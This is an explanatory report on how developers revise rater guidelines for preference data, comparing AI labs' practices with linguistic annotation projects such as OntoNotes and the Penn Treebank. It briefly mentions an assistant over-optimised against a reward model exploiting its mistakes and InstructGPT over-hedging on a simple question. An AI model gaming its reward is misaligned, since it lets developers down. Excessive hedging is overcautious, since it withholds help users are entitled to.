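# How rater guidelines are revised between rounds of preference data collection

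## Preference comparisons, rater guidelines and why they are revised

Companies that build AI assistants train them partly on human judgements of which response to a prompt is better. Paid raters (papers also call them labelers, annotators or trainers) make these judgements using written guidelines, which the companies often revise while they are still collecting data. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. According to an appendix, the instructions to raters "evolved over the course of the project" as the researchers gave raters feedback, changed the extra questions that raters answered about each response, and came to understand better what they wanted to measure. The researchers also amended passages that were confusing or inconsistent.

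OpenAI's researchers revised the guidelines partly to fix confusing passages and partly because they were still working out what they wanted while raters were labelling.

### From a comparison to an assistant

In a preference comparison, a rater reads two or more responses that a model has written to a prompt, such as a request to summarise a news article, and picks the best one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows an early interface from Anthropic in which the rater holds a conversation with the model and chooses between two possible answers. Raters could not declare a tie because the scale had eight points and no midpoint. Anthropic then reduced each rating to better or worse for training.

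OpenAI's raters did more work per prompt. They saw between four and nine responses, scored each from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice or expressed a moral judgement, and then ranked the whole set. Ranking four responses yields six pairs and ranking nine yields 36, so about 33,000 training prompts produced roughly ten times as many comparisons.

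No company can put a rater in front of every response that a model writes during training. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict what raters would choose. It reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, *r*. The usual design follows the Bradley-Terry model of choice, which turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

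Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a one-point lead gives 0.73. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. With a one-point lead, this penalty is 0.31 if the rater picked the higher-scored response and 1.31 if the rater picked the other one.

If two raters read an unclear guideline differently and label the same pair of responses in opposite ways, the combined penalty on their labels is lowest when the responses have equal scores. The reward model therefore learns to treat the responses as equally good, and its scores may not reflect the distinction the guideline was meant to make.

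The last stage trains the assistant. The assistant writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the assistant towards responses that score higher. OpenAI added a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, because an assistant trained too hard to raise its score will exploit the reward model's mistakes. The developer can then collect new comparisons of the improved assistant's responses and repeat the process. A round is one batch of data collection, after which the guidelines or the model may change.

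A single line in the guidelines can affect how the trained model answers. OpenAI had told raters to reward epistemic humility, or willingness to admit uncertainty. When a user asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there was no way to predict the result accurately, citing the cannonball's size, weight and density, although the pumpkin would explode. Ouyang and colleagues suspect, but do not show, that the instruction was partly to blame.

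Preference training is a smaller part of post-training than it was in 2022. Lambert describes it as one of three stages today, alongside training on example answers and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. Language models now also supply some of the preference judgements, though he says nobody outside the laboratories knows what share.

### What the guidelines contain

OpenAI published an excerpt from the instructions for its final evaluations of InstructGPT. The excerpt says responses should be helpful, truthful and harmless, and lists examples under each criterion. A helpful response answers the question the user meant to ask, and doesn't assume that "football" is the American game. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, a truthful response rejects the premise instead of saying "It's not totally clear".

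The instructions then cover trade-offs between these criteria. Truthfulness and harmlessness usually matter more than helpfulness, although OpenAI had put helpfulness first while collecting its training data. However, the rater should prefer the more helpful response if it is much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task is not in a high-stakes domain such as medical or legal advice. In borderline cases, the rater should ask which response they would rather receive from a customer assistant. Beyond that, raters should use their best judgement.

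Look at what the exception hangs on: "much", "slightly", "high stakes". Two careful raters can both apply it exactly as written and disagree.

When a company buys comparisons from a data vendor, the two similarly agree on the instructions before work starts, according to Lambert, and the documents cover corner cases and priorities in extensive detail. In the reward-model project that *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes, each pair of responses instead comes with its own guideline, plus notes on the type of task and how controversial it is, and the rater judges by those. No single document has to cover everything, but the project needs a great many small guidelines, each of which can also be badly worded.

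It is hard to establish how closely the large laboratories follow either pattern today. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of the whole process. He writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with its full human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, could not determine whether some of the published quality checks for Meta's Llama models covered preference data or only the example answers used earlier in training. The discussion here therefore still relies heavily on a paper from 2022.

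### Why a first draft fails

The most obvious problem is that nobody can foresee the prompts. InstructGPT's prompts came mostly from OpenAI's customers. Nearly half asked the model to generate text, and the rest ranged from brainstorming to classification to casual chat. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, argue that guidelines can only come close to giving a clear verdict on every possible item. Even long legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation, and the Facebook moderator guidelines that leaked in 2021 ran to 300 pages.

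Other failures come from terms that raters lack the information to apply. Early in the InstructGPT project, raters had to say whether a response was "potentially harmful". OpenAI dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how somebody would use the text. A toxic paragraph does harm in a customer chatbot but may be useful to an engineer training a toxicity filter, and raters could not know which use applied. OpenAI switched to narrower questions, such as whether the response denigrates a protected class or contains violent content.

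Criteria also conflict. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) describes separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety, and gives the example of detailed bomb-making instructions, which may be helpful to the person who asked but are unsafe. Separate guidelines let a rater apply one standard at a time, but they don't settle which standard should take priority when the assistant has to give one answer.

The responses themselves also change. Meta collected its Llama 2 comparisons in weekly batches. As the assistant improved, its responses became less like those the reward model had been trained on, which can quickly make a reward model less accurate. Meta therefore gathered new comparisons from the latest version before each new round of tuning. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) similarly describes a weekly update to the pool of models that wrote responses for comparisons involving images and other media.

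The guidelines presumably become outdated in the same way. A rule against a particular mistake helps raters choose only while the model still makes that mistake, and no rule yet covers its new mistakes. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example, Meta's chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, which went through 15 versions between January 2024 and September 2025. The team changed the raters' questions in response to feedback from live use, new abilities such as image generation, and failures it wanted to fix. Two questions stayed throughout: whether the response refused something it should have answered, and whether it repeated a stock pattern or phrase. Keeping those two fixed helps the team tell whether the model got better or the questions got easier, which it could not do if every question changed each round.

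### Agreement rate and kappa

Disagreement between raters is the usual sign that a guideline's wording is at fault and needs revision. The agreement rate is the share of items on which two people give the same label. For the raters who produced InstructGPT's training data, it was 72.6 per cent, plus or minus 1.5 points. Ouyang and colleagues consider this quite high for so complex a task, and note that researchers in an earlier project on summaries agreed with each other 73 per cent of the time. The reward models' success rates were similar. They predicted the choices of raters whose labels they had trained on 72.4 per cent of the time, and those of unfamiliar raters 69.6 per cent of the time.

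Some of that agreement is luck, since two people who flip coins will agree on half the items. Kappa is a measure that takes the luck out:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement rate and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the rate expected by chance. On a balanced two-way choice, where each option gets half the labels, *p*<sub>e</sub> is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50. An agreement rate of 73 per cent then gives (0.73 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.46, which is a bit less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

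The 0.46 is a rough conversion because OpenAI's interface encouraged raters to mark ties when two responses seemed about equally good, and a third option changes the chance rate. OpenAI then dropped the ties when training the reward model.

The balance between labels matters even more. In an experiment by Röttger and colleagues, 20 people judged whether each of 200 Twitter posts was hateful, going by their own feelings. They agreed 73.9 per cent of the time, almost the same rate as OpenAI's raters, yet kappa (in Fleiss' version, for more than two raters) was only 0.20. These figures imply a chance agreement rate of about 0.67, which occurs when roughly four labels in five are the same. Preference comparisons mostly avoid this problem because the labels are just "first" and "second". If the interface shuffles the order of the responses, the split stays close to even whatever the responses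 contain.

Neither number can be calculated unless several people label the same item. Most InstructGPT comparisons had only one rater, to save money. A developer who wants to measure agreement has to pay several raters to label the same set of items, called a shared pool.

### The revision loop

With a shared pool in place, revision can run as a loop of five steps.

1. Collect. Raters label a batch under the current guidelines, and some of the items go to more than one rater.
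2. Compare. Researchers compute the agreement rate or kappa and pull out the items on which raters chose differently.
3. Diagnose. For each conflict, someone works out whether a rater misapplied a clear rule or whether the rule was missing, vague or at odds with another rule.
4. Rewrite. The researchers change the wording, add an example or set a priority between criteria. If the wording was fine, they retrain the rater and leave the text alone.
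5. Retest. Raters apply the new text, ideally to some of the same items, and the researchers check whether the conflicts have gone and whether new ones have appeared.

The practice of revising annotation guidelines between rounds is older than AI assistants. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) describes the conventional process, in which several annotators label the same documents during a pilot phase and the team refines the guidelines until agreement is good enough. People who join later label a small set of documents with known answers. If their agreement with those answers is too low, the team can retrain them, but it is better to fix the guidelines.

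Working out why a label is wrong is the hard step because, as Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024) point out in *Let Guidelines Guide You*, the label doesn't show whether the guidelines were unclear or the annotator misread them. They had annotators record which guidelines applied to each sentence instead of labelling it. This exposes the annotators' reasoning, but a batch of 100 sentences took about 150 minutes, compared with 60 for ordinary labelling. Only two people used each method, so the exact ratio means little, though it is unsurprising that recording guidelines took longer.

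Ruggeri and colleagues also assume that the guidelines stay fixed once the real annotation begins. That assumption suits a fixed collection of documents much better than preference data, where the responses to be judged keep changing. In the typical vendor contract that Lambert describes, data arrives weekly over six weeks, the first weeks serve partly for calibration, and the buyer expects to discard a larger share of the early batches. The pilot therefore overlaps with the real collection, and labels made under a rule's earlier wording may already be in the training set when its wording is finalized.

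Ouyang and colleagues give little detail on retesting in the InstructGPT paper. They report agreement rates by group of raters, not by version of the instructions, so readers can't tell which changes helped. They say that the effect of different instruction sets on the labels and the finished model needs more study.

### Prescriptive and descriptive guidelines

Röttger and colleagues argue that whether disagreement between raters is a fault depends on what the data is for. Prescriptive guidelines set one standard, which raters must apply even if they disagree with it. Descriptive guidelines ask for the rater's own view, so the resulting data resembles a very detailed opinion survey. In their hate speech experiment, the descriptive group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?", while the prescriptive group judged whether the post met written criteria. Raters in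 the prescriptive group agreed with each other far more often.

Revision has different aims under prescriptive and descriptive guidelines. Under prescriptive guidelines a disagreement is, in their phrase, "a call to action", because either a rater misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines were inadequate, and revision should continue until raters converge. Under descriptive guidelines the same disagreement may be what the researchers set out to collect, and kappa can show at best how subjective the task is. These guidelines may still need revision because raters may misunderstand the question or the buttons, but the aim is to ensure that everyone answers the same question while leaving them free to disagree. A jump in agreement after a rewrite would be welcome in a prescriptive project, but in a descriptive one it might mean that the new wording had started to lead the raters.

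Guidelines for AI assistants tend to combine prescribed criteria with raters' own preferences. OpenAI's instructions set criteria and an order of priority, then ask which response the rater would rather receive. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that InstructGPT is partly aligned to the preferences of OpenAI's researchers, who wrote the instructions and answered raters' questions about edge cases. It is also partly aligned to the preferences of the roughly 40 contractors who rated responses. Röttger and colleagues warn against datasets that don't address whether raters should apply set criteria or their own judgement, because such datasets neither capture a range of beliefs nor encode one belief consistently.

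The mixture complicates the third step of the loop. When two raters disagree on a borderline case that the written rules don't cover, the researchers have to decide whether they have found a gap in the guidelines or an honest difference of opinion that the guidelines were meant to elicit. Lambert lists a version of this problem among the field's open questions, asking whether professional raters who are told to follow a set of preferences do so or follow their own values.

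## The annotate, adjudicate and revise cycle in linguistic corpora

Linguists were revising annotation guidelines long before anyone collected preference comparisons. From the late 1980s, research groups labelled large collections of text (corpora) with information about grammar, and later about meaning, so that programs could learn to add the same labels to new text. A program learns little from a distinction that annotators make at random, so the groups repeatedly labelled text, compared the annotators' labels and rewrote the guidelines.

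James Pustejovsky and Amber Stubbs codified this process in their textbook *Natural Language Annotation for Machine Learning* (2012). They call it the MATTER cycle, for model, annotate, train, test, evaluate and revise. "Model" here means choosing and defining the categories. Modelling and annotating also form a smaller loop within the cycle. A team repeats these two steps until the definitions work, and only then trains a program on the labels.

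### One turn of the cycle

*Text Annotation Handbook* (Stollenwerk, 2023) describes a recent version of the cycle for organizations that label their own text. Two annotators separately label each part of a batch. The team then merges their labels, highlights the conflicts, and meets to resolve them. This last step is called adjudication, and in some projects a single third person does it instead. The team saves time by meeting only about the items on which the two annotators disagreed.

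In one of the handbook's examples, annotators sort product reviews into positive, neutral and negative. In one review, the writer's brother calls a dishwasher the best ever and the writer disagrees. An annotator could label the review negative, because the writer's opinion is negative, or neutral, because it contains both views. Both readings are reasonable, so the team has to choose one and add it to the guidelines, because adjudication alone would correct this review but leave similar ones just as unclear.

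*OntoNotes* (Hovy, Marcus and colleagues, 2006) gives the clearest account of a full cycle. It describes a project to label English, Chinese and Arabic text with several layers of information. One layer recorded word senses, for example whether "drive" means operating a vehicle or forcing someone to do something.

The team started from WordNet, an electronic dictionary that makes very fine distinctions in meaning. It listed 22 senses of "drive", and annotators had never agreed well on such small differences. A linguist therefore arranged each word's senses in a tree, with broad distinctions at the root and WordNet's senses at the leaves, and divided the tree into groups. Each group had grammatical and semantic criteria for the annotators.

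Two annotators then labelled a sample of 50 sentences containing the word. The team calculated their agreement rate and drew up a confusion matrix, a table showing which senses the annotators had mixed up. If agreement was below 90 per cent, the linguist revised and clarified the groups, and the word went back for another test. Only words that passed went on to full annotation. In the project's diagram of the procedure, two or three people define the senses, two label the test sample and one adjudicates.

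Annotators tested the word senses before the main annotation began, so a poorly defined sense failed after 50 sentences. When a preference project's pilot overlaps with the real collection, raters can apply a poorly defined rule to real data before the pilot exposes the problem.

### Merging the senses that annotators confused

Suppose two annotators agree on 38 of the 50 sentences, or 76 per cent, and eight of their 12 disagreements are between the same two senses. If the linguist merges those senses, agreement rises to 46 out of 50, or 92 per cent, and the word passes without either annotator changing their judgement of any sentence.

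Merging categories can never lower the agreement rate, because two labels that matched before still match afterwards. A team could reach any target by merging enough categories, but would lose information. Kappa would offset some of the gain because it corrects for chance matches, which become more common with fewer categories, but the OntoNotes threshold used the plain agreement rate.

Weischedel, Pradhan and colleagues (2012), in *OntoNotes Release 5.0*, the documentation for the final release, explain that OntoNotes generally created its senses by merging WordNet senses rather than splitting them. The project grouped the 22 senses of "drive" into seven. "Can you drive a truck?", "drive to school" and "the car drove around the corner" all fall under operating or travelling in a vehicle, since few applications would need to distinguish them.

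The groups also kept changing. In the 2006 paper, being driven by a passion is in a group about exerting energy, and driving a nail is in a group about forcing something into a position. By 2012, being driven by a passion was in the forcing group, and driving a nail was in a group about excavation, alongside driving a tunnel through a mountain. Neither table includes a reason for the moves. A program can merge two groups without new judgements by replacing their old labels with one, but to move the nail sense, someone has to look through every sentence with the old "forcing" label to find the ones about nails.

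### What the 90 per cent figure means

Fifty sentences is a small sample, so chance affects which words pass. If two annotators would agree on 85 per cent of a word's occurrences in the long run, they still have about a 22 per cent chance of passing by matching on at least 45 of the 50. If their long-run rate is exactly 90 per cent, they have about a 38 per cent chance of failing. Failed words are also retested. At 85 per cent, the annotators have a slightly better than even chance of passing at least one of three tests on fresh sentences, even if the rewriting achieves nothing. Hovy and colleagues don't specify whether the retest used fresh sentences. If it used the same ones, the annotators may have remembered them.

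The 2006 paper reports that pilot studies achieved over 90 per cent consistency on every layer, but it does not give sense results for individual words. It breaks down agreement only for coreference, the layer that links phrases referring to the same thing, such as a company's name and a later "it". Agreement was 91.8 per cent for ordinary coreference and 94.2 per cent for appositives, where one phrase renames another beside it.

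Both figures measure each annotator's agreement with the adjudicated version, which is an easier test than agreement between the annotators. If two annotators disagree on 10 per cent of items and the adjudicator always sides with one of them, each conflict counts against only one annotator, so their average agreement with the final version is 95 per cent. By the same arithmetic, 91.8 per cent would correspond to roughly 84 per cent between the annotators, though this conversion is loose because coreference scores may not be simple counts of items.

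The documentation for *OntoNotes Release 1.0* promised at least 90 per cent agreement on every layer, but Weischedel and colleagues later wrote only that the team "strove to ensure" it. The 90 per cent figure is most safely read as a threshold for individual words and a goal for the corpus.

The cycle did bring practical benefits. Hovy and colleagues report that annotators worked at least three times as fast with the grouped senses. They also cite a program that reached 86.3 per cent accuracy on verbs after training on the new data, 10 per cent higher than its developers' earlier result with ungrouped senses. Some of the gain in accuracy comes from having fewer senses to choose between.

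Two annotators can also agree on a wrong label. In *OntoNotes*, a later paper on the same corpus, Yu, Wu and Hovy (2008) looked for sense labels of this kind, using an automatic sense-labelling program to pick out suspicious cases. An adjudicator who receives only conflicts would never see these labels.

### The Penn Treebank and PropBank

The Penn Treebank, which began at the University of Pennsylvania in 1989, labelled American English with parts of speech and sentence structure. Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz described its first three years in 1993, by which time the corpus held more than 4.5 million words.

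Earlier projects had tended to add categories. The Brown Corpus, an American collection from the 1960s, had 87 simple part-of-speech tags, and some of its successors had between 135 and 197. The Treebank team used only 36, plus 12 for punctuation and currency symbols, partly to make tagging more consistent. Brown's annotators had always tagged "there" and "now" as adverbs, but had tagged "here" and "then" sometimes as adverbs and sometimes as "nominal adverbs", even in identical contexts. The Treebank team removed this inconsistency by dropping the nominal adverb tag.

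The Treebank team tried to merge tags only where users could recover the lost distinction from something else in the corpus. For example, it gave prepositions and subordinating conjunctions the same tag because the sentence structure distinguishes them, with a conjunction coming before a clause and a preposition before a noun phrase. This is a stricter standard than merging whatever annotators confuse. The team also split categories when necessary. Brown used one tag for the bare form of a verb, while the Treebank separated infinitives and imperatives from the present tense.

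No rule could determine the right tag for some words. The team did not want to force annotators into arbitrary decisions, so it let them give a word two tags when the text itself was ambiguous or when they were unsure. In practice, annotators used five recurring pairs, such as "adjective or noun" for a word that modifies a following noun.

An early experiment shows how a disagreement can expose a missing rule. Four annotators with graduate training in linguistics worked on eight samples of 2,000 words each, tagging some by hand and correcting the output of an automatic tagger for others. Correcting took 20 minutes per thousand words, against 44 for tagging by hand, and reduced disagreement from 7.2 to 4.1 per cent of words.

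One sample accounted for a disproportionate share of the remaining disagreement. It contained many instances of a symbol that replaced chemical and other formulas, and no guideline covered the symbol's part of speech, so each annotator had decided alone. Without that sample, disagreement fell to 3.5 per cent. If the eight samples count equally, the rate in that sample was about 8 per cent, more than twice the rate in the others. One sentence in the guidelines specifying the symbol's part of speech would probably have removed most of the excess.

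PropBank added a layer to the Treebank that shows who did what to whom. Its guidelines grew one verb at a time, as the team defined a set of numbered roles for each. A rule-based program made a first attempt at assigning the roles, and annotators corrected its output. In the entry for "offer", role 0 is whoever makes the offer, role 1 is the thing offered and role 2 is the recipient. The numbers stay the same whether a company offers a stake to the public or subcontractors "will be offered" a settlement.

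By the final OntoNotes release, there were 5,672 of these frames for English verbs and 1,335 for nouns. An annotator doesn't need all of these guidelines, only the general rules and the entry for the word at hand. When a linguist corrects the entry for one verb, the labels on all other verbs stay valid.

### Labels made under the old rules

Renaming a tag causes the least trouble, because a program can substitute the new name throughout a corpus without anyone rereading a sentence. In copies of the Treebank from before November 1992, singular proper nouns had the tag NP, which also stood for "noun phrase" in the sentence trees. According to a footnote in the printed article, *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English*, the team introduced the tag NNP to avoid confusion. Users still need to know which tag their copy uses.

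Changes to the analysis are harder. By 1993, Marcus and colleagues had noticed inconsistencies in their scheme. The rules attached a sentence-level adverb at one point in the tree when it came between an auxiliary verb and an adjective phrase, and at a different point when it came between an auxiliary and a verb phrase. Users were also asking for richer labels that would identify each verb's logical subject and object. The team planned to convert the existing trees automatically as far as possible and finish by hand.

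The richer scheme never covered as much text as the original one. According to Taylor, Marcus and Santorini, in eight years the project produced 3 million words with skeletal trees and somewhat over 2 million with logical relations marked.

Old labels can also lag behind new rules for years. Weischedel and colleagues write that the Treebank and PropBank guidelines had both been changed "a while back" to make the two layers consistent. Yet in the months before the final OntoNotes release in 2012, the Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes these corpora, was still revising the trees for one collection of translated Chinese text to match the new guidelines. OntoNotes built its other layers on those trees, so revising a tree could also misplace a PropBank label.

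These teams could keep correcting their labels because the text stayed the same and researchers still used it. A 1989 *Wall Street Journal* article was as good an example of English grammar in 2012 as when the annotators first read it.

### PrionNER's early and final rules

Dao, Ly and colleagues (2026) published their old annotation rules beside the new ones in *PrionNER*, which research projects rarely do. Their dataset contains 317 medical abstracts about prion diseases, a group of fatal brain disorders that includes Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD). Annotators used 31 labels to mark each mention of a symptom, test, treatment or other item.

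Two annotators first labelled 20 abstracts independently and reviewed their disagreements together, which produced the initial guidelines. They then divided the 247 training abstracts between them, 151 to one and 96 to the other, and refined the guidelines as problems recurred. Both then labelled another 70 abstracts, and the team measured their agreement before the two annotators settled the conflicts together. Finally, the team applied these decisions to the training abstracts so that all 317 abstracts would follow the final rules.

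The paper lists seven rules that changed. Dao and colleagues don't describe how they updated the old labels, so the right-hand column gives the minimum work each change seems to require.

| Item | Early practice | Final rule | Updating an old label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Brain" | Not an anatomical location | Anatomical location | Search for the word and check the context |
| "Died", "death" | Not a complication | Complication | Search and check the context |
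| Scan settings such as FLAIR | Imaging test | Imaging sequence | Relabel from a word list |
| Dates and lengths of time | Not consistently separated | "2013" is a time point, "12 months" a duration | Reread each passage |
| Autopsy | Explicit mentions of the procedure only | Also words such as "pathologically" | Search for the added words and check the context |
| Statistics | Often the whole phrase, as in "sensitivity of 61%" | The value alone, "61%" | Shorten the marked text |
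| "Heidenhain variant" | Not labelled as sporadic CJD | Sporadic CJD | Search for the phrase |

The final guidelines forbid labelling by keyword alone, so even the changes that look suited to search-and-replace cannot be made that way alone. For example, "brain" may be an anatomical location in one sentence, but in another it may be part of "brain biopsy", which has a different label.

The paper contains traces of the older rules. Its list of the most common marked phrases includes "sensitivity of 100%" and "specificity of 92%", although the final rule is to mark only the number. The dataset may still contain outdated labels, or the list may come from an earlier version of the dataset. The second explanation is plausible because the list counts 15 sensitivity labels, while the paper's table of label frequencies has only four. In either case, the team left something out of date after rechecking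 its work, even though the project was small enough for two people to read everything.

Across all labels, the two annotators had an F1 agreement score of 81.8. F1 is twice the number of exact matches divided by the combined number of items the two annotators marked, expressed as a percentage. Agreement on the revised labels varied widely. It was 90.3 for anatomical locations, which now included "brain", 80 for imaging sequences and 60.6 for time points. For complications, one annotator marked 12 items and the other marked two, with no matches.

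At least one annotator may therefore not have seen the new rule about deaths, or the two may have interpreted it differently. There is no agreement figure from before the revisions, so nobody can tell from these scores how much the changes helped.

### Which of these remedies preference data has

Preference data has far fewer categories to merge. A rater comparing two responses chooses which is better, and merging those two answers would leave nothing to train on. Developers can merge degrees of preference, as Anthropic did when it reduced its eight-point scale to better or worse. This removes disagreements about how much better a response was, but raters can still disagree about which one was better.

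A tie is the closest equivalent to the Treebank's double tags, because it spares the rater an arbitrary choice. Even if the developer leaves ties out of training, as OpenAI did, they are useful for revising the guidelines, since many ties on one kind of prompt may point to a criterion that raters can't apply.

The extra questions that raters answer about each response are more like linguistic categories, and a developer can merge, split or delete them. The OntoNotes team usually merged categories that annotators couldn't tell apart, whereas OpenAI split the category "potentially harmful" because it was too broad to apply.

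Linguists could also appeal to evidence outside the annotators' opinions. Weischedel and colleagues give a test for whether a noun describes an event. "John has a party" suggests a habit, as in "every Friday", so "party" is probably an event. "John has a cold" describes John at this moment, so "cold" is probably a state. Two annotators who disagree about a noun can both apply this test.

Theory did not settle every question, though, and in borderline cases linguists often made a ruling and applied it consistently. Marcus and colleagues did not intend to favour any one theory of grammar, and they describe their approach to the syntactic labels as highly pragmatic. To be consistent with one kind of bracket around adjectives, they had to mark either every case or none, and they chose none. Weischedel and colleagues call the set of event nouns "fuzzy" and accept that the point where an event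 becomes a gradual change is a matter of choice.

AI developers can make rulings too, for example through Röttger and colleagues' prescriptive guidelines. An adjudicator can check some criteria for responses against outside evidence, such as whether a factual claim is true, a program runs or a summary keeps to a word limit. There is no such check for whether an answer is too blunt, or whether some extra help is worth a small extra risk, so the adjudicator has to go by the developer's policy. If the policy doesn't cover the case, someone has to decide what the policy should be.

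The larger difference is how many labels a change can affect. Regrouping the senses of "drive" doesn't affect the labels on "run", but an overall preference combines every criterion in a single choice. A new sentence about caution in medical answers could therefore reverse labels on any prompt that touches on health, and the old labels don't record which criterion decided them. The affected labels are easier to find when raters judge each criterion separately, as with Meta's separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety.

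Developers could copy the 50-sentence test almost unchanged. Two raters would apply a draft rule to 50 pairs of responses, and the rule would go into the guidelines only if the raters agreed often enough. The result would stay valid for less time than it did in OntoNotes, because the next version of the assistant may write kinds of responses that the 50 pairs didn't include.

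## How raters' questions reach researchers

A developer can't settle a case that the guidelines don't cover until someone there learns of it. Comparing different raters' labels for the same item reveals some of these gaps, but many items have only one rater. If a rule makes no sense for one of those items, the researchers will probably find out only if the rater tells them.

### OpenAI's summarisation project

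*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes in unusual detail how raters and researchers talked to each other. The team at OpenAI trained a model to summarise Reddit posts, using raters' choices between pairs of summaries.

In an earlier project, several of the same researchers had found that raters' idea of a good summary differed from their own. The raters liked summaries that copied text from the source, and the trained model copied heavily. For the new project, the team instead collected labels in large batches, retraining the model between batches, and kept in close contact with the raters.

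The researchers first compared many summaries themselves. They hired a few raters to do the same task, discussed the disagreements with them, and only then drafted instructions for a larger group. This let them address some questions before most of the raters joined.

The instructions listed six qualities of a good summary, generally with the more important ones first, but said there were no hard and fast rules for trading one off against another. Raters would learn to make these trade-offs "through practice and feedback on our website", so they had to learn part of the standard from the researchers instead of the written instructions.

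During onboarding, OpenAI's new raters labelled a common set of summaries as paid training. For some pairs, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Without the explanation, a rater couldn't tell whether the other summary lost because it omitted a key fact or because it was clumsily written. OpenAI kept the raters who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough.

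Once the main collection began, 10 to 20 per cent of each rater's items came from a shared pool. The researchers compared the labels and could show raters the cases they had disagreed on. This catches misreadings that a chat room can't, because raters who are confident they understand a rule have no reason to ask about it.

The researchers also went back to labelling from time to time to measure how often each rater agreed with them. Raters marked their confidence on a nine-point scale, and the researchers worked out how confident each rater had to be for their choices to match the researchers' 80 per cent of the time. They used only labels above that threshold when choosing between reward models. Labelling again presumably also showed them how well their instructions worked on summaries from newer models.

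Throughout the project, raters could ask questions in a shared chat room, come to office hours or, occasionally, talk to a researcher on a one-to-one video call. They could also use the labelling website to raise concerns about an item or explain a decision.

Stiennon and colleagues don't report how many questions raters asked or how many led to changes in the instructions. They credit the whole procedure for the raters' high agreement with researchers (77 per cent on one subset), so nobody can tell how much of it came from the chat room and how much from, say, dismissing the weakest raters. The procedure also became more rigorous during the project, so the earliest labels came from raters who had received less help. Each new reward model trained on all the labels collected so far, including these.

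### What each channel is good for

The channels differ in how quickly a rater gets an answer and in who else hears it.

| Channel | Most useful for | Who hears the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Shared chat room | Quick questions about the item on the rater's screen | Everyone who reads the thread |
| Office hours | Questions that need some back and forth | Whoever attends |
| One-to-one call | A rater whose choices keep differing from the researchers' | One rater |
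| Scheduled meeting | Problems that several raters have run into | Whoever attends |
| Written feedback on a label | Showing how a rule applies to a real item | Usually one rater |
| Comment box in the tool | Faulty items and reasons for a close choice | Nobody, unless someone reads the comment and replies |

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) used many of the same raters for a harder task, summarising whole novels. Researchers and raters exchanged feedback frequently on Slack, a workplace messaging service. A second rater often wrote detailed feedback on a finished task, and the first rater had a chance to respond. These responses are useful for revising guidelines because sometimes the reviewer has misread the rule. The exchange also leaves a written record, attached to the task, of how two raters read the same guideline differently.

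A comment box lets raters record a doubt alongside the item that caused it, so the researcher doesn't have to reconstruct the case later. But comments can easily go unused. Wu and colleagues collected free-form notes on the tasks at various points, along with other extra data, and they write that none of this affected the main work. They were keeping it for future experiments.

OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) describes weekly meetings where the company answered questions from the people who rated ChatGPT's responses and clarified its guidance. Some of that guidance was broad, such as "avoid taking a position on controversial topics", and a rater applying it would soon need to know which topics count as controversial.

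A weekly meeting suits a question like that, since the answer affects many raters and may need some thought. It works poorly for a problem that comes up the morning after a meeting, because the rater has to guess or wait six days. OpenAI's description is good evidence that the meetings took place but weak evidence of what they achieved, because OpenAI published it while answering complaints that ChatGPT was politically biased and gave no example of a rule that changed because of a rater's question.

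### Anthropic's lighter instructions

Anthropic, by contrast, largely let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant when it collected the data for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). The raters, mostly from the online task marketplace Mechanical Turk, talked to a model and chose the more helpful of two responses at each turn. In a separate task, they tried to provoke harmful responses and chose the more harmful one.

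The researchers gave several reasons for this. They thought human feedback was most valuable where people have complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to write down, and long instructions would have meant trying to write them down. They also expected varied data to be very valuable, and hoped that this variety and the "wisdom of the crowd" would give as good a return on their money as a smaller, more intensively checked dataset.

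Anthropic selected raters by spot-checking their writing rather than by checking whether they agreed with its researchers, because writing was much easier to check. It guessed that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also be good judges of responses.

Anthropic opened a Slack channel for the raters it kept on and also corresponded with them by email. The stated purpose was to make sure that pay was fair and to hear about problems. When raters pointed out that one type of model responded more slowly, which made each task take longer, Anthropic raised the pay. The channel evidently worked for complaints about the job, but raters had less reason to use it to ask what a rule meant, because there were few rules.

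Afterwards, Anthropic found that its raters agreed with its researchers only about 63 per cent of the time, which it described as poor compared with OpenAI's projects. Low agreement was less serious for Anthropic, which asked raters for their own views, than it would have been for OpenAI, which trained raters to match its researchers. In Röttger and colleagues' terms, Anthropic's task was mostly descriptive.

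Some of the labels were bad by almost anyone's standard. Anthropic had told raters that lying isn't helpful, yet they often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work. The researchers hadn't expected raters to do much fact-checking. Telling raters to click the links would probably have caught many of these cases, though it would have slowed them down. When Anthropic chose which raters to keep, about 20 people had produced roughly 80 per cent of the data.

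### When a vendor stands in between

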